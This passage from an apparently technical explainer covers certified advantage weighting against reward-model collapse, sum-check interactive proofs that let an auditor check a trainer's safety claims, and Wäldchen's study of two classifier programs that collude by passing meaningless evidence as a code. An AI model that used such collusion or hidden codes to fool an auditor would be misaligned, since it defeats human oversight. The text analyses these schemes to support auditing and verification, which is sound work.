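where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. A response with advantage 0.6 whose vector lies 3 from the average has a radius of 0.2. With the same advantage at a distance of 12, the radius is 0.05.

During training, the method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δⱼ. With ε = 0.1, a response with Δⱼ = 0.2 keeps half its influence. A response with Δⱼ = 0.05 gets a factor of −1, so training pushes it in the opposite direction. Scoring already produces all the quantities needed, and the method added no measurable time per step.

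The certificate guarantees that a sign is stable, but the sign can still be wrong. If the reward model gives gibberish a very high score, the radius can be very large too. The certificate also assumes that the vectors h stay fixed, and it covers only the sampled responses, so it can't rule out a spurious high reward on any other response.

To test whether stable signs are more likely to be correct, Ono and colleagues compared the signs from a small reward model with those from a stronger one. They used eight responses to each of 500 prompts and sorted the responses into ten groups by radius. The two models agreed more often in groups with larger radii, but the paper reports no correlation coefficient for this trend. The correlations it does report, 0.72 and 0.67, are between the radius and whether the small model's sign survives random noise in all its weights or in its input vectors.

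With this method, a one-billion-parameter summarisation model beat reference summaries 60% of the time, as judged by the stronger model, compared with 21% for ordinary training. Ordinary training had peaked at 56% before collapsing, so most of the gain came from avoiding the collapse. Using only the size of the advantage, without the distance between vectors, gave 54%. The method gave no improvement with a different 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same task (66.0% against 66.9%).

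### Proofs supplied by the trainer

Proof logs already let a developer do the heavy computation and an auditor with less computing power check it, but some safe networks have no short log unless NP = coNP. An interactive proof avoids this limit by replacing the written proof with an exchange in which the auditor asks the developer random questions and accepts a tiny chance of being fooled.

Suppose the network takes n-bit inputs, and let V equal 1 on each input that violates the requirement and 0 on all others. The network meets the requirement exactly when V sums to 0 over all 2ⁿ inputs. The sum-check protocol lets an auditor check such a sum without computing it.

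The first step is to turn V into a polynomial. A computer's calculation can be written as a logical formula, with extra variables for the intermediate results. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, "a and b" becomes ab, and "a or b" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). As a tiny stand-in for a network's formula, take "(x or y) and not x and not y", which is never true. It becomes

V(x, y) = [1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)] (1 − x)(1 − y).

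The trainer claims that the four values of V at x, y = 0 or 1 add up to 0. The conversation goes like this:

1. The trainer adds up V over y alone and sends the result, g(x) = x − x². The auditor checks that g(0) + g(1) = 0.
2. The auditor picks a random value for x, say 5, and computes g(5) = −20. The trainer now has to show that V(5, 0) + V(5, 1) = −20.
3. The trainer sends h(y) = V(5, y) = 4(y − 1) − 16(y − 1)². The auditor checks that h(0) + h(1) = −20.
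4. The auditor picks a random value for y, say 3, and computes h(3) = −56. The formula for V also gives V(5, 3) = −56, so the auditor accepts.

If the true total were not 0, the trainer would have to send a false g to pass the first check. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two values of x. If the auditor picks x from a million values, the false g will almost certainly give a wrong number, and the trainer must then defend that number with another false polynomial. In the last step the auditor compares the trainer's answer with V itself, and the lie comes out. (Real versions do the arithmetic modulo a large prime, which keeps the numbers short.)

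The auditor's work grows only polynomially with the size of the network, even for networks that have no short written proof of safety. The trainer's work doesn't shrink, because the protocol in effect counts the violations, which is at least as hard as deciding whether there are any. Computing even the first polynomial directly means summing over at least half of all inputs, or about 6 × 10²³ for a robot with five 16-bit sensor readings.

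Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer whose verifier has already found a proof can use related protocols to convince an auditor that a checker would accept a very long proof log, without the auditor reading it. The trainer must still find the proof, which can take exponential time.

Some researchers have applied the format to individual decisions. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) studies classifiers made of two programs. The first selects a piece of the input as evidence, and the second receives only that piece and accepts or rejects it. For a constraint classifier, the evidence might be the sentence that makes a text harmful. An auditor estimates how often the second program accepts evidence from harmful texts, and how often an adversary can find a piece of a harmless text that it accepts. Both estimates are averages over a dataset, so neither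 proves the classifier is sound on every input.

The two programs could also collude by using meaningless evidence as a code. In one of Wäldchen's examples, four of the five images in a class each show a different letter, and the fifth shows many digits. Outside the class, four images each show one digit, and the fifth shows all the letters. Each letter is as common outside the class as in it, so seeing one is no evidence that an image belongs to the class. Yet a program that assigns an image to the class whenever it is shown a letter is right about four in five images, both inside and outside the class.

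Wäldchen proves that finding the most deceptive code of this kind is NP-hard and, under a further conjecture, hard even to approximate. This hardness helps the auditor, but it is again a worst-case result, and Wäldchen warns that it doesn't rule out deception.
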